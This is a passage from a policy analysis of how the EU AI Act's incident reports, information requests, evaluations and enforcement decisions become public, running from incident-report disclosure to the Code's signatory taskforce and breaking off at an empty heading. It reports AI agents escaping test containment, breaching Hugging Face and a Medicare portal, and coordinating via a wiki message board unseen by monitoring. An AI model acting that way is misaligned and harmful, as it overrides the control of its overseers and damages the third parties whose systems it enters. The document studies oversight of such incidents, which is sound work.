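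The date would also show whether OpenAI sent the report before or after the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The Next Web calls it the first serious-incident report of the enforcement period, but it is more accurate to call it the first that the Commission has publicly confirmed.

The date seems unlikely to be a trade secret or to help anyone misuse a model. The Commission's best reason for withholding it is that the date might be evidence in a case about late reporting, and publishing it could appear to prejudge that case. This could justify withholding it while the Commission decides whether to act, but not indefinitely.

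In Australia, the public can make this kind of judgment. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent breached a government Medicare data portal in June 2026, and that the government did not find out until September. Australians can see how long the delay was without having any confidential information about the agent.

*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI was not obliged to report the wiki incident, and the lack of measurable harm supports this. The Commission has not said which duty the report was meant to fulfil. If OpenAI treated the takeover as a cybersecurity breach, it had five days to report it under the Code, but there was no deadline if the incident met none of the definitions.

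Lawyers also disagree about whether providers must report incidents involving unreleased models. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that Commission officials consider the exemption no longer applicable once an escaped agent affects people outside the lab.

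### What the AI Office has published about incidents

The AI Office does not appear to have published a count, summary, warning or lesson based on any incident report. It may have published something that attracted little attention, but the Commission did not mention one in its reported statements on the two cases.

On 31 July, a Commission official told reporters that the recent incidents showed how important it was for developers to monitor their models. This was the closest thing to a lesson, and it was sensible, but anyone who had read the news could have concluded the same. It would have been more useful to tell other companies what to look for, such as agents leaving messages in software that was only meant to install packages.

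The closest thing to a public count of incident reports may be a figure from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Faisal reports that in October she cited more than 20 documented cases in 2026 in which leading AI companies had lost control of a model. He does not say who documented them. Some could come from incident reports to the AI Office, but she could also have taken the figure from public sources, so it does not show how many reports the Office has received.

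OpenAI has published much more. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October the company had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Researchers can compare these cases and look for common causes, which they cannot do with a single report whose contents are secret.

The 19 cases can't substitute for an official count, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish and when. It also uses a broader category than the AI Act does, since an agent can misbehave without causing serious harm, and some cases may have involved unreleased models. The public may therefore be able to read about more incidents at OpenAI than the company has reported to the AI Office. Readers also can't use the figure to compare OpenAI with its competitors, because a company that looks harder for problems, or is more willing to admit them, will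 publish more cases.

Other companies have disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had gained access to three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google reported in September that a Gemini model had also accessed three companies' systems during a test. The AI Office is best placed to compare such incidents because it can ask every provider the same questions.

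The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also runs a public database of AI incidents. Its entry on the July breach, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), includes a short AI-generated summary and an explanation of why the event counts as an incident. The entry shows that a public body can list an incident without revealing secrets, but this is easy when the companies have already announced it. The database would not help with an incident known only to the provider and the AI Office.

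### Whether confidentiality leads to better reports

The main argument for keeping incident reports confidential is that providers will write more honest ones. A provider has to describe its own failures, often within days and before it understands them. If competitors, journalists and people who might sue could read the first report, the provider's lawyers would have good reason to make it as short and vague as possible.

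OpenAI's changing account of the Hugging Face breach gives this argument some support. The company's first public statement did not mention the warning signs from May, perhaps because its investigation had only just begun. A regulator can accept a first account as provisional and ask for corrections, but the public is less forgiving. A company that expects to be accused of hiding something might prefer to reveal nothing until it has finished investigating.

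Honesty also matters because the AI Office depends on companies to notice incidents and decide which ones to report. A company can be fined for not reporting a serious incident, but the definition leaves room for judgment, as the wiki case shows. If every report became public, companies would probably interpret the duty more narrowly and stop reporting borderline cases. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue for letting companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that the law does not punish those that actively look for problems.

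However, confidentiality can prevent other companies from learning from an incident. According to Faisal, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents of its own. The timing strongly suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted the review, although Anthropic may have had other reasons. If OpenAI had told only the AI Office, Anthropic might have had no reason to look unless the Office had passed on a warning. Article 78 would have allowed a warning that left out the sensitive details.

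Outsiders can also find incidents that companies miss. The Next Web reports that none of the monitoring in place caught the agents on the German wiki, and that outside researchers discovered them. People are more likely to find similar cases if they know what earlier ones looked like. For example, after reading about the wiki, the owner of another abandoned website might check it for thousands of strange new posts.

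Public information also lets people check a company's explanation. Shortly after the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena listed what the public still didn't know, including how secure the test environment was, how OpenAI had detected the breach and whether there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI's August report answered many of these questions, and its answer about earlier warnings was embarrassing for the company. Arnold and Llerena also noted that many of the best questions had come from academics, sceptics and employees of AI companies, most of whom would never see a confidential report.

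In a voluntary investigation, METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes the investigation's limits as even more frightening than its findings. The AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

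The argument about honesty is strongest for the first report and for technical details that could help attackers, and much weaker for a report's existence, its date and the type of harm involved. A company cannot easily make these facts vaguer to protect itself, and outsiders need them to judge whether the reporting system works. The Commission has already disclosed that the wiki report exists, apparently without losing OpenAI's cooperation.

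Whether to publish the root cause is harder to decide, because it can be the most useful part of a report for other developers but also the most embarrassing for the provider and the most dangerous to publish too early. The Commission could wait until the provider had fixed the problem and sent its final report, then publish the general cause without the prompts or the code. In the Hugging Face case, the public might have had to wait several months for information that OpenAI published in August. If a company chose not to disclose the cause, the Commission's publication could be the only way for the public to learn it.

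## What becomes public from information requests, evaluations and enforcement

The AI Act does not require the Commission to publish any of the steps it takes against a model provider, from requests for information to fines. By early December 2026, the Commission had confirmed sending requests to more than 30 companies and had named two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic. It had not released the questions or the answers. It had also not announced that it had evaluated any model or opened any proceedings, although it was reportedly preparing cases against both companies.

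### The steps in order

The Commission can start by requesting information from a provider and end by imposing a fine or ordering a recall. It can skip some of the steps in between, but under Article 93 it can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concerns.

| Step | What happens | Duty to publish | Known use by early December 2026 |
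|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | The provider must supply documents or answers | None | More than 30 companies |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office or appointed experts test the model | None | None |
| Structured dialogue (Articles 91 to 93) | The Office and the provider talk before a formal step | None | None |
| Corrective measures (Article 93(1)) | The provider must comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None | None |
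| Binding commitments (Article 93(3)) | The provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission makes the offer binding | None | None |
| Preliminary findings (Article 101(2)) | The Commission sets out its case and the provider replies | None | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider pays up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None, but the Commission informs the Board as appropriate | None |

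Article 94 gives providers the same procedural rights that EU product law gives to manufacturers and sellers. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how the provider can challenge it. Except in urgent cases, it must also hear the provider before taking the measure. These rights keep the provider informed about its own case but don't make any of that information public.

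### The first requests for information

The public first heard about the requests on 26 August, two days after the AI Office sent them, when Virkkunen described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said the Commission wanted to know how providers stop people, or AI, from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety advice and how they monitor the use of their models after release. Other questions concerned copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

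It is unclear how many companies received the safety questions. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. Euractiv gave the same figure, but only for the copyright requests. If Euractiv was right, the safety questions may have gone to far fewer companies.

In early September, Regnier confirmed that the requests had two strands, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. The Commission still did not disclose who had received them, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, reports that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Virkkunen had said in August that some providers had received no request because the Commission was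 already in close dialogue with them. A list of recipients would therefore not have shown which companies were under the most scrutiny.

The Commission disclosed more about its information requests in October. Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin reports that one topic was whether providers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Three days later, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on an interview in which Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said several Chinese companies had also received requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then described the matter as the first test of the new powers.

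By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to a spokesperson, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission disclosed more about these requests than it had about any individual recipient in August, perhaps because both companies had already made their incidents public.

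The remaining details came from Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. On 2 December, he disclosed the date and title of the first requests and revealed that providers of systemic-risk models had received additional questions about Article 55. In his view, the requests showed that the Office expected providers to have already checked whether their models posed systemic risk, prepared their documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

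The Commission could publish its standard questions so that all providers, including those that had not received a request, would know what the Office expects. These questions would contain no provider's secrets. The Commission might have a reason to withhold questions about a particular incident, since they could reveal what it suspects, but that reason is much weaker for questions it sent to many companies at once.

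The case for withholding names is a little stronger, because readers may take a request as an accusation. But the Commission has often named companies under the DSA despite this risk. In October 2023, for example, it announced that it had sent X a request for information about illegal content, including terrorist content and hate speech. The DSA did not require that announcement either.

### Evaluations and access to Mythos

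No results of an Article 92 evaluation were public by early December, and the Commission does not appear to have begun one. Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic, so it was probably not formally evaluating either company's models over the summer's incidents. It could have been evaluating another provider's model, since it does not have to announce an evaluation.

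*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force two weeks before the first requests, sets out the detailed procedural rules. When the European Commission demands access to a model, it must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It can ask for the source code, the model weights and the infrastructure that runs the model, and for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

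The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the Office's tests, as far as is necessary to protect the evaluation. The provider might then not know which tests the Office ran or how the model performed. In that case, the provider could not include the results in any Model Report it published, and the public would depend entirely on the Commission for them.

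Outside experts could not publish the results on their own initiative either. They must keep sensitive information confidential under Article 78, and the professional secrecy rules for EU officials also apply to them. For example, an academic who found a serious flaw in a model could report it to the Commission but could not write a paper about it without permission. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or choose other experts through a public call or procurement. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation allows the Commission to keep a standing list of experts but does not require it to publish the list or say who tested which model.

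The European Commission's page *AI scientific panel* reports that the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies had lost control of models. The panel's members had signed declarations of confidentiality, so they also cannot freely share what they learned there.

The best-known dispute over model access concerned Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and took place before the Commission could compel access. On 11 May 2026, Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* quoted Regnier welcoming OpenAI's offer of access to its new model. He said the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed access to its models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic had also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and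 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began in August.

It may not have needed those powers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that Anthropic agreed in June to share the model after months of EU requests. By 10 September, according to Cornelißen, ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing them.

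ENISA's tests of Mythos do not appear to be an Article 92 evaluation. ENISA is a separate agency that supports the Commission on cybersecurity, and Anthropic agreed to share Mythos before the AI Office could compel it. It is not publicly known whether the Office has tested Mythos itself, what conditions Anthropic set, or whether ENISA may publish its results. Voluntary access is faster than a formal demand, and a provider may offer more if it trusts the tester. But the provider can make secrecy a condition, which it could not do if the Commission demanded access by a decision.

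Because evaluations are lacking, public debate still relies heavily on companies' own claims. In an open letter to EU leaders, three AI policy groups, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk's summary of the letter lists evaluation results and the amount of computation used in training among the claims that the EU should be able to verify. An Agence Europe headline gives an idea of the resources available for this, with about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff working on AI safety at the time.

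### Dialogue, commitments and corrective measures

Before it requests information, access to a model or a corrective measure, the AI Office can invite the provider to a structured dialogue. According to Christoph, a dialogue before an evaluation would cover the provider's internal testing, safeguards and procedures for reducing risk. The Act does not require a public record of these talks, or even public confirmation that they took place. However, an invitation restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, so the Commission has a good reason to keep a dated copy. A member of the public could at least ask for that document.

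In a dialogue about corrective measures, the provider can offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that there are no grounds for further action. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

The AI Act requires less publicity for commitments than competition law does. In competition cases, the Commission must publish a summary of the case and the proposed commitments before accepting them, so that customers and rivals can comment. Article 93 has no such requirement. Suppose a provider promised to add a certain number of human reviewers to the team that monitors its AI agents. Rivals and researchers might know whether that number was realistic, but they would have no chance to comment. If the Commission never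 published the promise, they also couldn't tell whether the provider had broken it.

Some corrective measures would be more visible than others. Customers would quickly notice if a provider withdrew a model from the EU, and a recall would be hard to keep secret because it affects companies that already use the model. An order to change an internal safeguard might go unnoticed. The public might still not learn why a model was withdrawn, because the company could present the withdrawal as a business decision and the Act would not oblige the Commission to correct this account.

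The procedural regulation also lets the Commission take interim measures in urgent cases, before it has opened proceedings. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can keep a model off the market on the basis of an apparent breach. The regulation does not require it to announce such a decision. The public would notice if a model that had already been announced did not appear, but might not learn of an order affecting a model that had not been announced.

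### Proceedings and fines

The Commission opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine. Competition rules expressly allow it to announce that it has opened a case. The procedural regulation for the AI Act neither allows nor forbids this, so the Commission can decide whether to do so, within the limits of Article 78. If it finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a decision. A downstream provider whose complaint started the case can comment first, but the public might never learn that the case existed.

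The press may learn of proceedings before the Commission announces them. Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. Those people said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, even though the Act exempts research.

After it opens a case, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The provider can see the file only after it receives these findings. It gets the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the provider can normally read the whole file unredacted, but they cannot show it to the provider.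 Nobody may use documents from the file outside the case or related proceedings, so a provider could not publish them to defend its reputation.

These rules say much more about who may see the file during a case than about what the public may read afterwards. Article 9 of the regulation forbids the Commission to disclose documents it obtained for the proceedings "in so far as they contain business secrets or other confidential information". By implication, it may disclose the rest. The same article gives it several ways to prevent companies from claiming too much:

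- It can ask a company to justify each claim of confidentiality separately.
- It can require a non-confidential version of a document, with a short description of every redaction.
- If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.
- If the Commission disagrees with a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it can announce that it will disclose the information. The company has a week to object, and the Commission can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision that takes effect at least a week later.

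The Commission could use these powers to prepare a decision for publication. Article 9 lets it set a deadline for companies to identify secrets in "any part of a Commission decision", which suggests that others are expected to read the decision. In the dispute over X's risk assessment, the Commission worried about having to judge for itself which passages were sensitive. Under the procedural regulation, it could make the company explain why each passage is sensitive.

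Article 9's main limitation is that it appears to apply only after the Commission has opened proceedings. It would not cover a Model Report submitted under the Code, or a reply to one of the August requests, unless the document became part of a case.

The last step is a fine. The Act requires the Commission to inform the Board about fines, as appropriate, but not to inform the public. The Commission would probably announce a large fine anyway, because part of the purpose would be to deter other companies, but its press release could leave out most of the reasoning. If the provider challenged the fine, the General Court would publish a notice summarizing the provider's arguments, and later a judgment. The public might therefore learn more about a disputed fine than about one the provider paid without a challenge.

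Sources differ on the maximum fine for ignoring a request for information. Christoph puts it at 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, but *Article 101* applies the same 3 percent ceiling to providers that fail to answer, or answer incorrectly, as to those that breach the Act's other rules. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a provider for not replying. This resembles competition law, where a company can ignore a "simple request" without being fined but must answer a formal decision. Article 101 makes no such distinction. The August requests were also titled "simple request", so publishing their standard text would show whether the Commission intended to follow the competition model.

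### The duty to publish decisions under the Digital Services Act

Article 80 of the DSA requires the Commission to publish its main enforcement decisions against very large platforms and search engines, including decisions on interim measures, binding commitments, breaches, fines and periodic penalty payments. Each publication must name the parties and give the main content of the decision, including any penalty. The Commission must consider the need to protect confidential information, but cannot use this as a reason to publish nothing.

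In August 2024, the Commission made legally binding a commitment by TikTok to withdraw a rewards programme that the Commission suspected of being addictive. Article 80 of the Digital Services Act required it to publish that decision. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement for decisions about providers of general-purpose models, and the procedural regulation does not add one. If an AI company made a similar commitment to withdraw a dangerous feature of a model, the Commission would not have to publish its decision.

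A similar gap exists within the AI Act, because the publication duty introduced by the Omnibus covers AI systems but not models. The Commission might therefore have to publish a penalty over a company's chatbot, but not one over the model that powers it.

The DSA's publication duty covers only the later steps, not requests for information or preliminary findings, although the Commission has often announced both. If the duty had applied to model providers, it would not have required the Commission to disclose anything more about the August requests, but it would matter once the Commission accepted commitments, ordered measures or imposed fines. Article 80 also sets no deadline, and disputes over redactions can delay the full text of a decision.

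Publication would be particularly useful in the first cases, which may settle how the Commission interprets the Act. If the Commission fined OpenAI or Anthropic over the summer's incidents, it would have to explain why the exemption for research did not protect them. Other providers that test unreleased models would want to read that explanation. The Commission could publish its legal reasoning without disclosing how the agents had escaped.

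Article 78 would allow the Commission to publish such a decision with the sensitive passages removed. But without a duty to publish, the Commission may publish selectively, for example by publicising its successes and saying little about cases it closed without a result.

### Embedded evaluations

The AI Office is also considering a form of testing that could inform the public without a Commission decision. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations. Embedded evaluators are independent but work inside a company for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's, including to internal models, staff and documents. The closest existing example is METR's work at Anthropic.

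An embedded evaluator would know far more than an outsider who tests a finished product. It could read incident records, examine how the company monitors its own agents and learn about new training methods in advance. It could also notice problems that no one had thought to ask about. A regulator can demand similar access under Article 92, but only for an evaluation with a defined purpose, and everything its experts learn is subject to Article 78. That article would not necessarily cover an evaluator working under an agreement with the provider, so what the evaluator could publish would depend on the agreement. Under some agreements, an evaluator invited by the company might be free to tell the public more than an expert appointed by the Commission.

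The call cites three proposals: a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum on minimum conditions for embedding evaluators, a white paper by the research organisation GovAI, and a set of principles from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models. The Office endorses none of them. It asks participants to submit their own ideas, which it will combine into one document for discussion. The call itself raises the main options on publication.

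| Issue | Options raised in the call | Closest existing rule or practice |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators may publish | The terms of their work, the access they received and the access the company refused, their methods, findings and evidence | METR published its main conclusions about Anthropic and listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss |
| When a provider may redact or delay | Agreed grounds and a maximum delay | The Code limits most delays for certain independent evaluators to 30 business days |
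| How to mark removals | State what the provider removed and whether it affects the conclusions | The procedural regulation lets the Commission demand a description of each redaction |

An evaluator's right to disclose that it was refused access may be the most valuable of these. Suppose an evaluator reports finding no sign that a model had tried to avoid monitoring. Readers would trust that finding more if the evaluator had seen all the logs than if it had seen a sample chosen by the company. The evaluator could say which of these it had seen without revealing anything in the logs.

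Redactions are harder to regulate because only the provider and the evaluator know what a redacted passage contains. An agreement could list permitted grounds, such as security, personal data and trade secrets, but a provider could still apply them too broadly. The AI Office could settle disputes, and it might already have the full text as part of the Model Report. But it would need staff to read the text, and it would become partly responsible for any passage it allowed the provider to remove.

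A maximum delay is easier to enforce. The Code's limit of 30 business days is a reasonable starting point for most findings. Fixing a flaw might take longer if the company has to retrain the model. In that case, the evaluator could announce that it has a finding and publish the details later.

Marking a removal burdens a provider very little. If a company removes a passage about a serious failure of its monitoring, readers could learn from a note that the missing passage weakens the conclusion, without learning what the failure was. Even this note might damage the provider's reputation, but that is a poor reason to let readers rely on a conclusion that the evaluator no longer considers complete.

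Stronger rights to publish could make companies less willing to admit evaluators. The Code does not guarantee independent evaluators anything close to working inside the company, so a provider that fears an embarrassing report could refuse to let them in. A sensible compromise would be to require disclosure of the terms of the work, any refused access, and the existence and importance of redactions, and to let the parties negotiate over the evidence itself.

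The workshop could influence what the Office expects, though it will not create binding rules. The Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art evaluations, and the workshop is meant to establish what that standard means for embedded evaluations. The call also includes the question of how the Office should judge evaluators whose earlier work is confidential. This would be easier if evaluators could publish more of their findings.

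## Guidance, studies and pooled forecasts

The Commission publishes much guidance and research on general-purpose models, but almost none of it openly draws on what the AI Office has learned from supervising providers. The closest example is a July 2026 caution about clauses that let a provider change its safeguards when a competitor releases a less safe model. The Office has also considered combining providers' forecasts into a single industry-wide estimate of future risk, but neither an estimate nor a decision to produce one was public by early December 2026.

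### The documents and their evidence

| Document | Date | Author | Evidence used | Provider data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on the scope of providers' duties | July 2025 | Commission | A public consultation and advice from outside experts | None apparent |
| Six studies on classifying models | 14 October 2025 | Outside experts, for the Commission's Joint Research Centre | Technical and scientific analysis | None apparent |
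| List of signatories | Updated since 2025 | Commission | Signed forms | Names only |
| Answers to common questions about general-purpose models | 2026 | AI Office | Questions from webinars and consultations | None apparent |
| Summaries of Signatory Taskforce meetings | After each meeting | Commission | Discussions with signatories | None linked to a provider |
| Report on the qualifications of external evaluators | 21 October 2026 | AI Office | Its own proposal and comments from experts at 19 organisations | None apparent |
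| Study of risk responsibilities within companies | 28 October 2026 | The Commission department that contains the AI Office | Legal interpretation and practice in other industries | None apparent |

The Commission issued the guidelines before providers had duties for it to supervise. They give indicative criteria for deciding what counts as a general-purpose model, when it poses systemic risk and when a modification creates a new model, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. A smaller version of a model still counts as general-purpose if the larger model it came from did, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. The guidelines also let a provider contest the presumption of systemic risk with evidence about its model's capabilities. The Commission may have received several such arguments since then.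 If it revised the guidelines, it could explain what kinds of evidence had persuaded it, and other providers would learn from cases that are otherwise secret.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, released its six studies two months after the duties began, but experts had worked on them between September 2024 and June 2025. The studies cover training computation, the definition of a general-purpose model, modified models, high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks and the reach of a model. They are mostly about which models the Commission should supervise, so they could not include findings about the models it supervised.

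One of them, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), proposes that the Commission consider safety benchmarks as well as capabilities when it classifies a model. A safety benchmark is a standard set of tests for harmful behaviour. A model with unremarkable general abilities might still readily help with a cyberattack, which a test of general ability would miss. To limit costs, the most expensive tests would be run only on models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses.

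The evidence for this proposal was public. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations and open testing tools such as those of the UK AI Security Institute, and warns that evaluations written by AI models can be unreliable. He considers tests for cyberattacks fairly mature and tests for harmful manipulation still at an early stage. OpenAI's public summary of its Framework is also weak on manipulation, for which it sets no risk tiers. Vanschoren had therefore used published material to identify a problem that the AI Office later encountered in a provider's Framework.

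Vanschoren thanks two Google DeepMind researchers for discussions, and the editors thank the AI Office for its input. Such conversations can pass on some of what a provider knows, but they are very different from access to its Model Report. The editors warn readers not to take the content as the position of the Commission or the JRC. The study was slightly out of date when it appeared because it relied on the third draft of the Code, which had 16 commitments on safety and security, while the final Code has 12 across all three chapters.

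The October 2026 study of risk responsibilities came out late enough to use supervisory evidence. It interprets Commitment 8 of the Code, under which a signatory must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the owners, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. Signatories must describe these roles in their Frameworks, so the AI Office should have had several real examples to compare. The European Commission's description of the study's method mentions no such comparison. The study produced a set of priorities and a detailed checklist.

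The study concentrates on the allocation of roles because the need for clarification is greatest there. That judgment could come from supervision, perhaps because several signatories had left it unclear who owned a risk or had asked the Office what the terms meant. It could also come from a lawyer who found the text vague without having seen any Framework. A provider can use the checklist in either case, but a member of the public would want to know which explanation is right.

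At a workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office proposed a system for scoring the external evaluators that providers hire to test their models. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators would need expertise in the risk they test for and freedom from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants suggested clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence, and the Office answered their questions in a report it published in October. The report gives the Office's current views, which may change.

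The Office can see from Model Reports which evaluators signatories hire. It may have designed the scoring system to fix weaknesses it noticed there, but the Commission presents the report as a response to experts' comments. Evaluators can learn from the report what the Office expects, but the public does not learn how many of signatories' current evaluators would meet those expectations. The Commission says it aims to develop and communicate "(parts of)" the scoring system, so some criteria may remain internal.

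These requirements concern evaluators that providers choose. In its June call for participants, the European Commission excluded the requirements for scientific panel members and for experts it may appoint itself under Article 92. The planned workshop on embedded evaluations will build on the same work, but the Commission has not promised to publish the document that combines participants' ideas.

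CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office compiled its answers to common questions from stakeholder consultations and webinars for the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme that helps companies prepare for the Act. Readers can therefore assume that somebody found each point confusing, but they can't tell how many companies asked about it. The answers probably don't cover weaknesses in a model's safeguards, since a provider is unlikely to raise those in a webinar. The template for incident reports is similarly limited because it sets out what providers should report without describing what others have reported.

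### Changes to the list of signatories

The list of signatories is the only document in the inventory that clearly contains information from individual providers. In spring 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's official web page for the Code, listed 28 signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter. By September, the Commission listed 21, again with xAI separately. Eight names were gone, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and there was one new name, AI Studio Delta. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI were on both lists.

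The page gave no reason for the changes. It said that new signatories might not appear immediately, which could explain a late addition but not eight removals. The removed companies may have withdrawn, or the European Commission may have decided that they should not have been listed. They would not have been disqualified for lacking a model, because its *General FAQ* allows potential future providers to sign.

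If the Commission removed the companies after checking them, the shorter list is a result of supervision, but readers have no way to know that. A short note giving the number of withdrawals and removals would have made this clear without revealing anything about a model.

The list also shows little about how signatories behave. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and a company can stay on the list while the Office questions its conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic were signatories when they received requests for information about loss-of-control incidents.

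### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories discuss how to apply the Code consistently. A document called the Vademecum contains the Taskforce's rules of procedure and a list of its members. Meta is not a signatory, so it has no place in the Taskforce and would depend on public summaries or its own contacts with the Office to learn what the signatories had heard.

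At the fourth Taskforce meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how providers can monitor their models after release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Data on how people use a model and how it behaves can complement tests done before release. For example, a provider might find that customers had connected its model to tools its testers never considered, and then reassess the risk.

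The discussion then turned to "marginal-risk" clauses, which some providers include in their Frameworks in case a competitor is less careful. Suppose a company has promised not to release a model that can plan a cyberattack until it has certain filters, and a rival then releases an equally capable model without filters. The company could argue that its own release would now add little danger because attackers can already use the rival's model. A marginal-risk clause would let the company release its model with weaker safeguards.

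The argument can be correct for a single release, but if every provider relied on it, the least careful one would in effect set the safeguards for all of them. Each provider might also overestimate what its rivals' models can do, since that would give it a reason to release its own. The AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

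The Office made a concern about providers' Frameworks public without naming anyone. Other companies could check their own clauses, and outsiders learned that the Office saw a danger in them. However, the published accounts leave out how many signatories have such a clause, whether any has used it, what circumstances would count as exceptional, and whether signatories objected.

The accounts also differ slightly on what the clauses allow. CADE's first article refers to providers advancing their models' capabilities in response to competitors, while CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* refers to changing their safety approach. A company could do either alone, by building a stronger model with the same safeguards or by weakening the safeguards on an existing one. The Office's caution applies to both readings, but a provider drafting a clause would need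 the exact wording.

Some of this information is available elsewhere. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anyone who read it could have raised the same concern as the Office. The July discussion may therefore reflect confidential Frameworks, public ones or a question from a single signatory.

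The account of the copyright discussion is more specific. CADE reports that signatories should publish information about the web crawlers they use to collect training data. This includes how the crawlers respect robots.txt, a file that website owners use to tell crawlers which parts of a site to avoid. Rightsholders should also be able to get automatic notice of changes. Providers must make this information public anyway, so the Office had little reason to be vague about what it expects.

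Neither account attributes a question or an opinion to a company, and neither reports a decision. This probably helps signatories speak openly in front of competitors, but readers cannot tell whether the Office was announcing a settled position, responding to a problem or testing an idea.

The meeting took place one day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems and three days before OpenAI said its models were involved. The Taskforce therefore could not have drawn lessons from OpenAI's part in the breach. A later meeting could have done so, but no summary of one appears to have been public by early December.

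### How a pooled forecast would work

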